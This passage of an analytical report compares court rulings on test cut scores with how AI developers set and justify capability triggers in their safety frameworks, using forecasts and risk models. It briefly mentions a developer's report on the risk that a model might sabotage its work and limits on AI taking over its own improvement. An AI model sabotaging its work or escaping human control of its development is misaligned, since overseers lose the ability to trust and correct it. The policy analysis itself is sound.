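Nine Black students sued Florida in 1978 over a functional literacy test that students had to pass to graduate. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for more evidence because the test "may have covered matters not taught in the schools of the state" (Education Week, 1981). Florida also had to deal with the lasting effects of its segregated schools. In 1983, about 3,000 students, 80 percent of them Black, stood to receive a "certificate of completion" instead of a diploma (Education Week, 1983). The trial judge eventually ruled for the state, according to Education Week's *Florida's Minimum-Competency Test Ruled Constitutional* (1983).

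Evidence that schools taught the material supports the choice of questions, but not the passing score. Texas had to defend its passing score more directly. From 1990, students had to pass tests in reading, mathematics and writing, which they first took in tenth grade. The passing score started at 60 percent and rose to 70 percent after a year. Students and Mexican American organisations challenged the requirement under due process and Title VI. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled on the challenge in *GI Forum Image De Tejas v. Texas Educ. Agency* (2000), after a five-week trial.

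The state's evidence for 70 percent was thin. Its previous graduation test had used the same percentage, committees of educators had given their views, and there was a general sense that 70 percent of the essential material was enough. The state also had projections of how many students would fail:

| Test | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73% | 67% | 50% |
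| Reading | 55% | 54% | 29% |
| Writing | 62% | 45% | 36% |

These projections estimate how many students would fail, which doesn't establish how much a graduate needs to know. (Officials thought the projections were too high because students try less hard on a trial test.) The old passing score is also weak evidence, because Texas had designed the new test to assess higher-order thinking. If the new questions were harder, keeping the same passing percentage raised the standard.

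Judge Edward Prado found that the test had a disparate impact. In October 1991, 67 percent of African American tenth graders failed, compared with 31 percent of white ones. But he required the state to show only a "manifest relationship" between the passing score and a legitimate educational goal, and he thought Texas had the right to decide how much a graduate must know. He cited an appeals court ruling that had accepted a 70 percent passing score on a bar exam as the examiners' considered judgement of minimal competence.

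Prado wrote that a state could not adopt just any cut score, and gave Texas credit for consulting educators, using trial data and phasing in the higher score. He mentioned no description of what students who scored 70 percent could do that students who scored 65 percent could not. He also distinguished the case from one about college athletes, in which another court had wanted an independent basis for an SAT cut score. In his view, a test of what students have learned is different from one that predicts how they will do later. That is a fair reason not to require that a cut score predict later performance, but it leaves the state with very little to prove about the score it chose.

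Retakes probably did more to make the requirement fair. Students had at least eight chances to pass before graduation. If attempts were independent, a student with a 50 percent chance of passing one of the tests on each attempt would have a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of passing it at least once in eight attempts. A student with a 20 percent chance each time would still have an 83 percent chance. Prado accepted that retakes made wrongful failures rarer and wrongful passes more common. For students who kept trying, the real standard was therefore lower than 70 percent, though nobody had chosen that lower standard.

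### Police officers and teachers in New York

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recounted in *Guardians Ass'n, Etc. v. Civil Serv. Com'n, Etc* (1980) that New York City set the cutoff on its 1979 police exam at 94 based on the number of candidates the department could absorb. The exam had 100 questions and attracted 36,797 applicants. The city had prepared the exam itself with some care. Staff interviewed 49 officers and 49 supervisors about their work, and about 2,600 officers rated the resulting list of tasks.

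In *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Service Com'n of City of New York* (1980), the Second Circuit agreed on appeal that the city's use of the exam violated Title VII, but it vacated the trial judge's remedy, which included a hiring quota. According to a sentence from the appeals decision reproduced on Syfert, a citation-lookup site, a cutoff unrelated to job performance violates Title VII if it produces racially disparate results. An employer with few vacancies may still want to hire from the top of the list, but it then needs evidence that someone who scores 94 will probably make a better officer than someone who scores 92.

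The Second Circuit suggested that a lawful passing score could be based on either a professional estimate of the ability the job requires or a "break-point" in the distribution of scores. A break-point is much harder to justify. If many candidates score below 70, many score above 76 and hardly anyone scores in between, a cut score of 73 will misclassify few people by chance, but the gap doesn't show that the people above it can do the job.

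In 2015, Judge Kimba Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the Second Circuit's approach to two New York State teacher exams and reached opposite results. African American and Latino candidates had passed the first, a test of the liberal arts and sciences, at 54 to 75 percent of the white rate. A panel of educators had helped to set the passing score by a procedure much like the Angoff method. James Outtz, the court's neutral expert, called the procedure typical. Wood nevertheless rejected the exam on 5 June in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015). The test's developer had started from college course requirements and never identified the tasks that teachers perform, so she could not tell whether the scoring selected people who would do the job better.

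On 7 August, Wood upheld the replacement, a test of academic literacy, in the second ruling that year by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Gulino, et al v. Board of Education, et al* (2015). Eighteen educators had used a modified Angoff method to recommend a passing score, and the state's education commissioner and department had then decided on the final one. Wood approved the final score in a few sentences, because the method was an accepted one and the panel had followed it. She did not report the panel's recommendation or the final score, or discuss how far the panelists had disagreed or whether the commissioner had changed their recommendation.

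The two panels did much the same thing, so their procedure can't explain the different results. New York had recently adopted detailed standards for what teachers must teach, and the new test covered the literacy skills in those standards. The first panel had no performance standard with a proven link to the job, and Wood was right that a good method could not make up for that. But while the new standards show that teachers need to read and write well, they don't show how well. To decide that, Wood relied on a panel of eighteen people, sixteen of them white and none Latino. She criticised the make-up of this panel and of several other groups that helped develop the test, but did not think it undermined the result.

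Following the testing profession's rules is only of limited help in court. In the June case, the city's expert, Chad Buckendahl, relied heavily on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Wood counted this against him because courts owe deference to the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies wrote, but not to the *Standards*.

### A running test for transit police

The Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs Philadelphia's public transport, wanted fitter police officers, so in 1991 it hired an exercise physiologist, Paul Davis, to design a test. Davis asked twenty experienced officers how fit the job required them to be, and they suggested running a mile in full gear in just under twelve minutes. A Justice Department brief, which JurisPro quotes, equates this to an aerobic capacity of about 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram per minute,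 the same as Kane's minimum for firefighters.

Davis thought anyone could meet that standard. He first chose 50 milliliters, then lowered it to 42.5 after concluding that 50 would exclude too many women. Applicants had to show this capacity by running 1.5 miles in twelve minutes. In 1993 and 1996, 55.6 percent of men passed, compared with 6.7 percent of women.

In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that SEPTA's studies justified its fitness cutoff. The studies showed that fitter officers made more arrests, but SEPTA's own statistician had testified that such evidence could justify any cutoff, since more fitness always meant better performance. The appeals court held that a finding that "more is better" has no bearing on where the minimum lies. A cutoff with a disparate impact has to measure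 "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question", and an expert's judgement alone is not enough to prove that it does. Judge Weis dissented and would have placed a lighter burden on employers when public safety is at stake.

The case went back to the trial judge, and SEPTA produced new studies comparing people who passed the run with people who failed it:

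| Measure | Success rate of those who passed | Success rate of those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve job standards | 70–90% | 5–20% |
| Minimum job standards, in another study | 80% | 33% |
| Responding to a colleague's emergency | 84% | 14% |

The Third Circuit upheld the cutoff in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2002) by two votes to one. The majority took "minimum qualifications" to mean that a person is "likely to be able to do the job". The women who sued had argued that the cutoff was too high if some people who failed could do the work. The majority's reading is more sensible, since some people below almost any cut score could do the job.

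These figures are much better evidence than the arrest studies, but they don't show that the cutoff should be 42.5. Suppose the chance of doing the job rises steadily from zero at a capacity of 30 to 100 percent at 55, and applicants are spread evenly over that range. With a cutoff of 42.5, the average success rate is 75 percent for those who pass and 25 percent for those who fail. With a cutoff of 37.5 the rates are 65 and 15 percent, and with 47.5 they are 85 and 35 percent. The gap is 50 percentage points in every case, so an employer could defend any of the three cutoffs by comparing the two groups.

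SEPTA needed to compare people just on either side of the twelve-minute cutoff, such as those who finished in 11:45 and those who finished in 12:15. The majority said in a footnote that projected success "dropped off markedly" beyond twelve minutes. A sharp drop there would strongly support the cutoff, but the figures in the opinion are averages for everyone who passed and everyone who failed.

Judge Theodore McKee, dissenting, asked what chance of success between 5 to 20 percent and 100 percent should be required, and why. He also pointed to officers who were already working with capacities below the cut score. Those with a capacity under 37 had made 13.6 arrests on average, compared with 13.9 for those at 48 or above. SEPTA had promoted ten officers who had failed their fitness tests. It had also mistakenly hired a woman who had failed the run, and she went on to win commendations and teach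 defensive tactics. One officer proves little, and arrests are a crude measure of police work, but licensing boards rarely have any evidence about how people below the cut score perform.

McKee also complained that SEPTA had chosen the cut score of 42.5 first and looked for support afterwards. To estimate how fit officers had to be to catch suspects, Davis had recruited 31 runners at the University of Maryland's track, nine of them from the university's team. Even without those nine, 14 of the remaining 22 were trained athletes.

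### Disparate-impact law after 2025

Most of these cases depended on disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

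None of this changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and neither a president nor an agency can repeal it. Applicants can still bring a case like the one against SEPTA, but they have to find their own lawyers and pay for their own experts. The Uniform Guidelines are less secure, because the agencies that wrote them can withdraw them. If they did, the Second Circuit's precedent on cutoffs would still bind trial judges in New York.

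Students had already lost much of their protection in 2001, a year after the Texas ruling, when the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. A student who challenged a graduation test today would have to rely mainly on due process or prove intentional discrimination.

### Whether a defensible cut score is a valid one

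An organisation that wants to win such a case should be able to show why it chose its cut score, that it used a recognised method, and that the standard reflects the job or the curriculum. These requirements are sensible and overlap with good procedural evidence. But neither Prado nor Wood asked for a standard error of the cut score, a result from a second panel, or information on how people just above the cut score performed. Even the SEPTA majority did not require a comparison with a lower cutoff.

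A legal victory can reasonably be counted as evidence of validity. Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong motive to look for weaknesses, as Cronbach wanted validators to do, and can demand documents and question experts under oath. Without the SEPTA trial, outsiders might never have learned how Davis arrived at 42.5.

How much a victory proves depends on what the court required. Texas won partly because Prado deferred to the state. The same evidence would probably have failed the Third Circuit's 1999 test, because it consisted mostly of officials' judgement. Appeals courts also defer to trial judges on questions of fact. The Third Circuit upheld the SEPTA findings in 2002 because they were not "clearly erroneous", which is weaker than finding them correct. The evidence that comes out at trial is therefore often more useful than the verdict.

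These laws also let people challenge a cut score only for being too high, and the people who sue are the ones who failed. Passengers who think a transit authority hires unfit officers, or parents who think a state licenses weak teachers, can't use disparate-impact law to have the score raised. A court can therefore find that a cut score isn't unlawfully high without deciding whether it is high enough to protect anyone.

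This limits what AI developers can learn from the cases, because setting a capability trigger's cutoff too leniently is the more dangerous mistake. A developer could do what the courts would want, recording its reasons, using a recognised method and tying its tests to a real threat, and still miss a dangerous model. To rule that out, it would need evidence about models that fall just short of the cutoff.

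## What AI developers publish about how their triggers were set

Outsiders trying to learn how a developer chose a capability trigger must rely mainly on the developer's safety framework, the framework's change log and reports on each model. These documents usually describe the dangerous capability and give some reason to worry about it. They contain much less about why the developer set the trigger at that level, which test results would show that a model has reached it, and who disagreed.

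### How three companies word their triggers

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has two triggers for biological and chemical weapons. The higher one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With the model's help, the team could take a weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19 from design to release. With AI no better than that of 2023, they would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this.

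This performance standard is more definite than the one for Kane's lifeguard, who must swim out "some distance". It specifies the team, the task and the point of comparison, so two biologists could probably design similar tests from it. It also includes a reason for the level, which is that Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier to making such weapons.

That reason could be wrong. If obtaining materials were the harder part, a model could reach the trigger without adding much danger. A dangerous model could also fall short of the trigger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the current wording covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic adopted that wording in May 2026 to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the change.

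Google DeepMind's cyber trigger depends on harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from the September 2025 version of the company's framework. A model reaches the trigger if it helps enough with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's triggers depend on what a model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's trigger.

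Harm is closer to what people care about, but someone has to estimate it to tell whether a model has reached the trigger. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1 to 2 percent. The attack would be severe, but the additional expected harm is 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. From the wording alone, "severe scale" could refer to either the attack or the expected harm.

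Anthropic has no cyber trigger. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of its policy put off defining one and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

OpenAI's High trigger for AI research is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. This effect is hard to measure because nobody has compared how a laboratory performs with and without a thousand extra engineers.

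Anthropic's version is more exact. The trigger is met if a model can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

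The policy doesn't explain why the rate must double rather than rise by half, which in this example would mean 27 times. Anthropic does explain another choice. It would not consider the trigger reached if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed constant because other things were slowing down, since the steady trend might well continue. Because this reason is published, a critic could dispute it, for instance by arguing that the slowdown might end suddenly when new chip factories opened.

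The trigger also applies if Anthropic expects the rate to double. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. But an outsider would need Anthropic's forecast and its assumptions to check the 10 November decision, because no test of an existing model could settle the matter.

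### Who chose the level and who objected

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, company leaders decide after senior staff advise them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as a capability that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical as one that could create unprecedented new ways. This distinction explains why there are two levels, but not why Critical requires attacks on "many" systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These conditions determine which dangers get a trigger, but not how high it should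 be.

The most useful outside criticism on record concerns Anthropic's AI-research trigger. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but it considered the report's evidence inadequate and agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that people are poorly calibrated when they answer surveys like the one Anthropic had relied on. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A trigger set at full automation might therefore come too late, and the doubling rule is one way to deal with that.

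The table compares three of the triggers on the points that a reviewer of a cut score would check.

| | New biological weapons (Anthropic) | Critical cyber capability (OpenAI) | Automated AI research (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Specifies the team, the task and the help it would otherwise need | Describes the attacks but leaves "many" and "hardened" open | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of AI progress |
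| Operational cutoff | None fixed in advance | "Indicative thresholds" on automated tests; no figure in the August announcement about Astra | None fixed in advance, but the policy gives a worked example of doubling |
| Reason for the level | Scarce expertise is the main barrier | Could create unprecedented new ways to cause severe harm | Meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself |
| Who chose it | Two executives proposed it and the board approved it | Company leaders, advised by senior staff | Two executives proposed it and the board approved it |
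| Dissent or outside review | No dissent in the policy; later criticism from Mowshowitz | OpenAI thanked outside researchers for input on the framework | Readers prompted a clarification; METR found the evidence for ruling it out inadequate |

The last two rows are the furthest from good practice in standard setting. North Carolina published each panelist's recommended cut score, which shows that some wanted a much stricter one. Anthropic's policy contains no information about how many people considered the level of a trigger or whether any of them preferred a lower one. Its rules on outside review don't require this information either. Anthropic must obtain a full review when a risk report covers a model past the AI-research trigger and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish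 their disagreements. But they judge the risk report, and a separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means companies could close much of their shortfall by doing what a competitor already does.

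Many of the criteria concern other matters, such as audits and board oversight. The criterion closest to Kane's second assumption, that the standard suits the decision, is whether a company defines its risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is the largest risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Every company scored below 25 percent on this criterion. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition.

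If a company states its risk tolerance, others can show that a cutoff is too high. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance a year that its model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000 for a model that can break into four of ten simulated networks and 1 in 5,000 for a model that can break into five. A cutoff of six is then too high, because a model that can break into five exceeds the accepted risk without reaching the cutoff. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can show that a cutoff of six is worse than a cutoff of five.

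These scores measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does. They also measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a precise but badly placed trigger could score higher than a careful private process. The criteria follow a scheme that one of the study's authors helped develop, and other specialists might weight them differently. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. The results are also ageing, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

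### Stating in advance which results would count

A vague trigger does less harm if the developer states, when testing a model, which results would show that the model has reached the trigger. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that includes this disclosure. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

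Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability. It should also state what would have proved its conclusion wrong and whether it registered this before testing. Finally, it should report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about them.

Two cut scores, one to rule a capability out and one to rule it in, suit these tests better than a single one. Suppose biology students average 30 percent on a test of laboratory problems and specialists average 75. A developer might decide beforehand that a score below 30 rules out specialist-level help and a score above 75 rules it in. A score of 55 would do neither, so the developer would have to run a more realistic test. Bar examiners can't order a further test when a score falls in the middle. If the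 developer decided what counted as low only after seeing the 55, nobody could tell whether that score had influenced the decision.

McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers' reports on new models, often called system cards, frequently omit basic details of the tests. In one of their examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols but asked for written answers instead, which made the test harder and more realistic. Guessing earns some marks on a multiple-choice test, so 60 percent on the new version is not equivalent to 60 percent on the old one, and a cutoff or human average from the old version would no longer apply.

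In the more recent system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Zinner, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the AI-research trigger, "though this assessment is uncertain". This provides the overall conclusion requested in STREAM, and the admission of doubt is useful. Under STREAM, the card should also state what evidence would have reversed the conclusion, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to decide that beforehand. In February, Anthropic had already acknowledged, in connection with Claude Opus 4.6, that ruling out the AI-research trigger it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by also publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

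STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could comply with every item and still use a poor cutoff or report that it had registered nothing in advance. Perie's requirements for standard-setting reports go a little further, since they call for an evaluation of validity as well as a description of the procedure.

### What the law requires

The European Union asks for the most justification. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and to describe and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that used the word "many" to define a tier would have trouble showing that the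 tier was measurable.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and to publish a justification for any material change to the framework. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Anterola and colleagues report that both laws define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. These figures set how severe an event must be but not how likely, so a developer still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event is enough to require safeguards. Neither law requires it to explain why it didn't choose a lower threshold.

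SB 53 may encourage developers to set vague triggers. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would be easier to prove if the developer had promised to act when a model breaks into six networks than if it had promised to act when a model is "highly capable".

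In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers also be required to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. The risks include offensive cyber operations, for which Anthropic's own policy has no trigger. In November, the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining legislation that would include audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An auditor could check whether a company had applied its trigger honestly. A speed limit would itself be a cutoff, so legislators would need to choose the limit and justify it.

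### Why developers leave triggers vague

One reason is uncertainty about which tests to use. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified some of its testing in advance, including a safety margin based on how much larger a future model might be. In one domain, the company's tests were not designed to establish that margin, and it concluded that available techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the trigger. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

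This is a good reason to leave specific tests out of a policy that will last for years, but it does little to justify having no cutoff a week before testing a particular model, when the company knows which tests it will run. Bar examiners write new questions for every exam, but candidates know the passing score in advance.

Developers also had to describe some capabilities before any model had them. A panel of nurses has worked with barely competent colleagues, but nobody had seen a model close to Critical in 2023, when OpenAI wrote most of its framework. That was a fair reason for a rough description, but it became a weaker one once OpenAI had tested Astra and could compare the description with a real model.

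Security is another reason, because a detailed account of a biological test could show an attacker which steps matter. Anthropic withholds some details from its public reports on grounds of public safety. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which the developer leaves the sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. A developer can also publish the cutoff while keeping the questions secret, as exam boards do, since a hacker would learn very little from a cutoff such as "six of ten networks".

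Developers also want room for judgement, because a model may do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to its ability, or do well on one that turns out to be easy. They are right that no single score should automatically decide whether a model has reached a trigger. But members of an Angoff panel also use judgement, and the organisers still record what each of them thought. Unrecorded judgement is hard to trust when the people exercising it work for the company that a delay would hurt. Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate.

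### A record that a developer could file now

A developer could produce most of the missing evidence for its next model without new science. The example below uses invented details for a trigger like OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

| What the developer files | Example |
|---|---|
| Its reading of the trigger | "Many" means at least five kinds of critical system, such as power grids and hospital networks. |
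| The results that would count | Breaking into six or more of ten simulated networks rules the capability in. Two or fewer, after a month of trying to draw out the model's abilities, rules it out. Anything else leads to more tests. |
| The reasons, with the alternatives | The judges expect a model that manages six networks to succeed against most hospitals. Three of them preferred a cutoff of four. |
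| The people who chose the cutoff | Twelve judges, five of them from outside the company, with their financial interests and the number each gave before discussion. |
| Changes to the plan | Two of the networks proved faulty, and the testers replaced them before seeing any results. |
| The final decision | The company's leaders accepted the cutoff, or changed it and gave their reasons. |

The developer would write the first four entries before testing and leave a dated copy with an outside body. A critic could then see the basis for choosing six and argue for four instead, though the file wouldn't prove that six is the right number.

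It would also have cleared up an ambiguity about Astra. A model meets the trigger that OpenAI set out in August 2026 if it can exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in critical real-world systems or devise new attack strategies. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the trigger, which it described as the ability to exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. It did not mention the severity of the flaws or whether the systems were critical. This may only have been a summary in plainer words. If OpenAI actually applied the looser version, it was being cautious, but a later model could then fall below the Critical level simply because the company had gone back to the stricter wording.

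## Expert panels and risk models as evidence for an AI trigger

A developer that has recorded why it chose a cutoff of six networks still doesn't know whether other experts would have chosen four. A licensing board can check its own cut score this way by convening a second panel or trying a second method. For AI triggers, the nearest equivalents are surveys in which experts estimate how much a capability would raise the risk of harm, and risk models that calculate the harm from its components. To set a trigger using either one, someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. The trigger is then the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that amount.

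### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if developers also added safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

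A fivefold increase in risk would be a reason to set a trigger at the point where AI matches the best virologists. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The institute later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a nearly identical event. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3 percent. But o3 had passed the virology test before the second survey began, so the median should have been closer to 1.5 percent if the second panel had shared the first panel's view of what passing meant. Safeguards and the larger share of superforecasters may explain part of the gap. Still, the matching medians are weak evidence that the panels agreed about how risk changes with capability,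 which a trigger depends on.

Individual forecasts in the second survey varied enormously. The middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The median is steadier. If the forecasts followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of repeat panels of 77 people would have a median within a factor of 1.8 of the long-run value. For panels of nine, the factor would be about five. (The real forecasts were lopsided, so these figures are rough.)

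The choice of panelists can matter as much as their number. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on an earlier exercise in which domain experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of engineered pathogens killing more than 1 percent of humanity. The domain experts, only 14 of whom specialised in biosecurity, put the risk at 0.18 percent a year up to 2030, and the superforecasters put it at 0.04 percent.

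### How far the spread moves a trigger

Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would depend on the result of a future trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with help from AI. The median forecast was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly risk of at most 0.5 percent. The table compares the median forecaster with two hypothetical ones, one whose estimates are always half as high and one whose estimates are always twice as high.

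| Novices who succeed with AI | Half the median | Median forecaster | Twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.35% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.65% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Trigger for a 0.5% limit | 37.5% of novices | 15% of novices | Already reached |

The last row assumes that risk rises in a straight line between the results the forecasters considered. The two invented forecasters differ only by a factor of four, much less than the actual spread. Yet one would say that AI had already reached the trigger, while the other would set the trigger at a success rate of more than a third.

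The regulator could avoid some of this by limiting the increase in risk instead of its level. If the limit were a doubling, all three forecasters would put the trigger at 20 percent of novices. This agreement follows from the table's assumption that their estimates differ by a constant factor, and we would need individual answers to check whether real forecasters' estimates do. A doubling also adds much less risk for a forecaster who starts at 0.005 percent than for one who starts at 1 percent, so the two might reasonably want different precautions.

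### Two panels with the same evidence

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has tried to link scores on AI tests to estimates of harm. In its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The researchers described the model by the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The five tasks used had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate alone, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

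The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without AI. They estimated 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because those two had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The researchers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable. Both groups had the same material and procedure, so they were replicate panels, although the researchers pooled their results. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later compared the two groups in *Scalable Delphi* and found that their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, with one group consistently lower. The standard error of a two-panel average is half the difference between the panels, so it would be about 8 points here. That is as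 large as the effect the experts attributed to the models of the time. If a developer set its trigger at a 40 percent chance of success, one panel might judge that a model had reached it several tasks before the other panel did.

A larger SaferAI project had only one human panel. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten components of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business at five levels of AI capability, and revised them after a workshop. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

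The researchers also had an AI model answer as five simulated experts. Its probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were as much as 70 percent lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible when the choice of panel can change them that much.

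### Calculating the expected harm

A risk model makes it possible to see which estimate is responsible for a disagreement like this. Anterola and colleagues, who want minimum triggers that apply to every company, start from

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between two such products:

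extra harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

They add this up over all kinds of attack and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is nearly 0 for a model that stays inside the company, 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, and 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can then remove its safeguards.

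Suppose that, without AI, criminals attack hospitals 1,000 times a year and succeed 10 percent of the time, causing $5 million of harm per success. The expected harm is $500 million a year. A publicly available AI model raises the number of attacks to 1,200, and each simulated network it can break into, out of ten, adds two percentage points to the chance of success. A model that breaks into five networks therefore raises that chance to 20 percent, and the extra harm is

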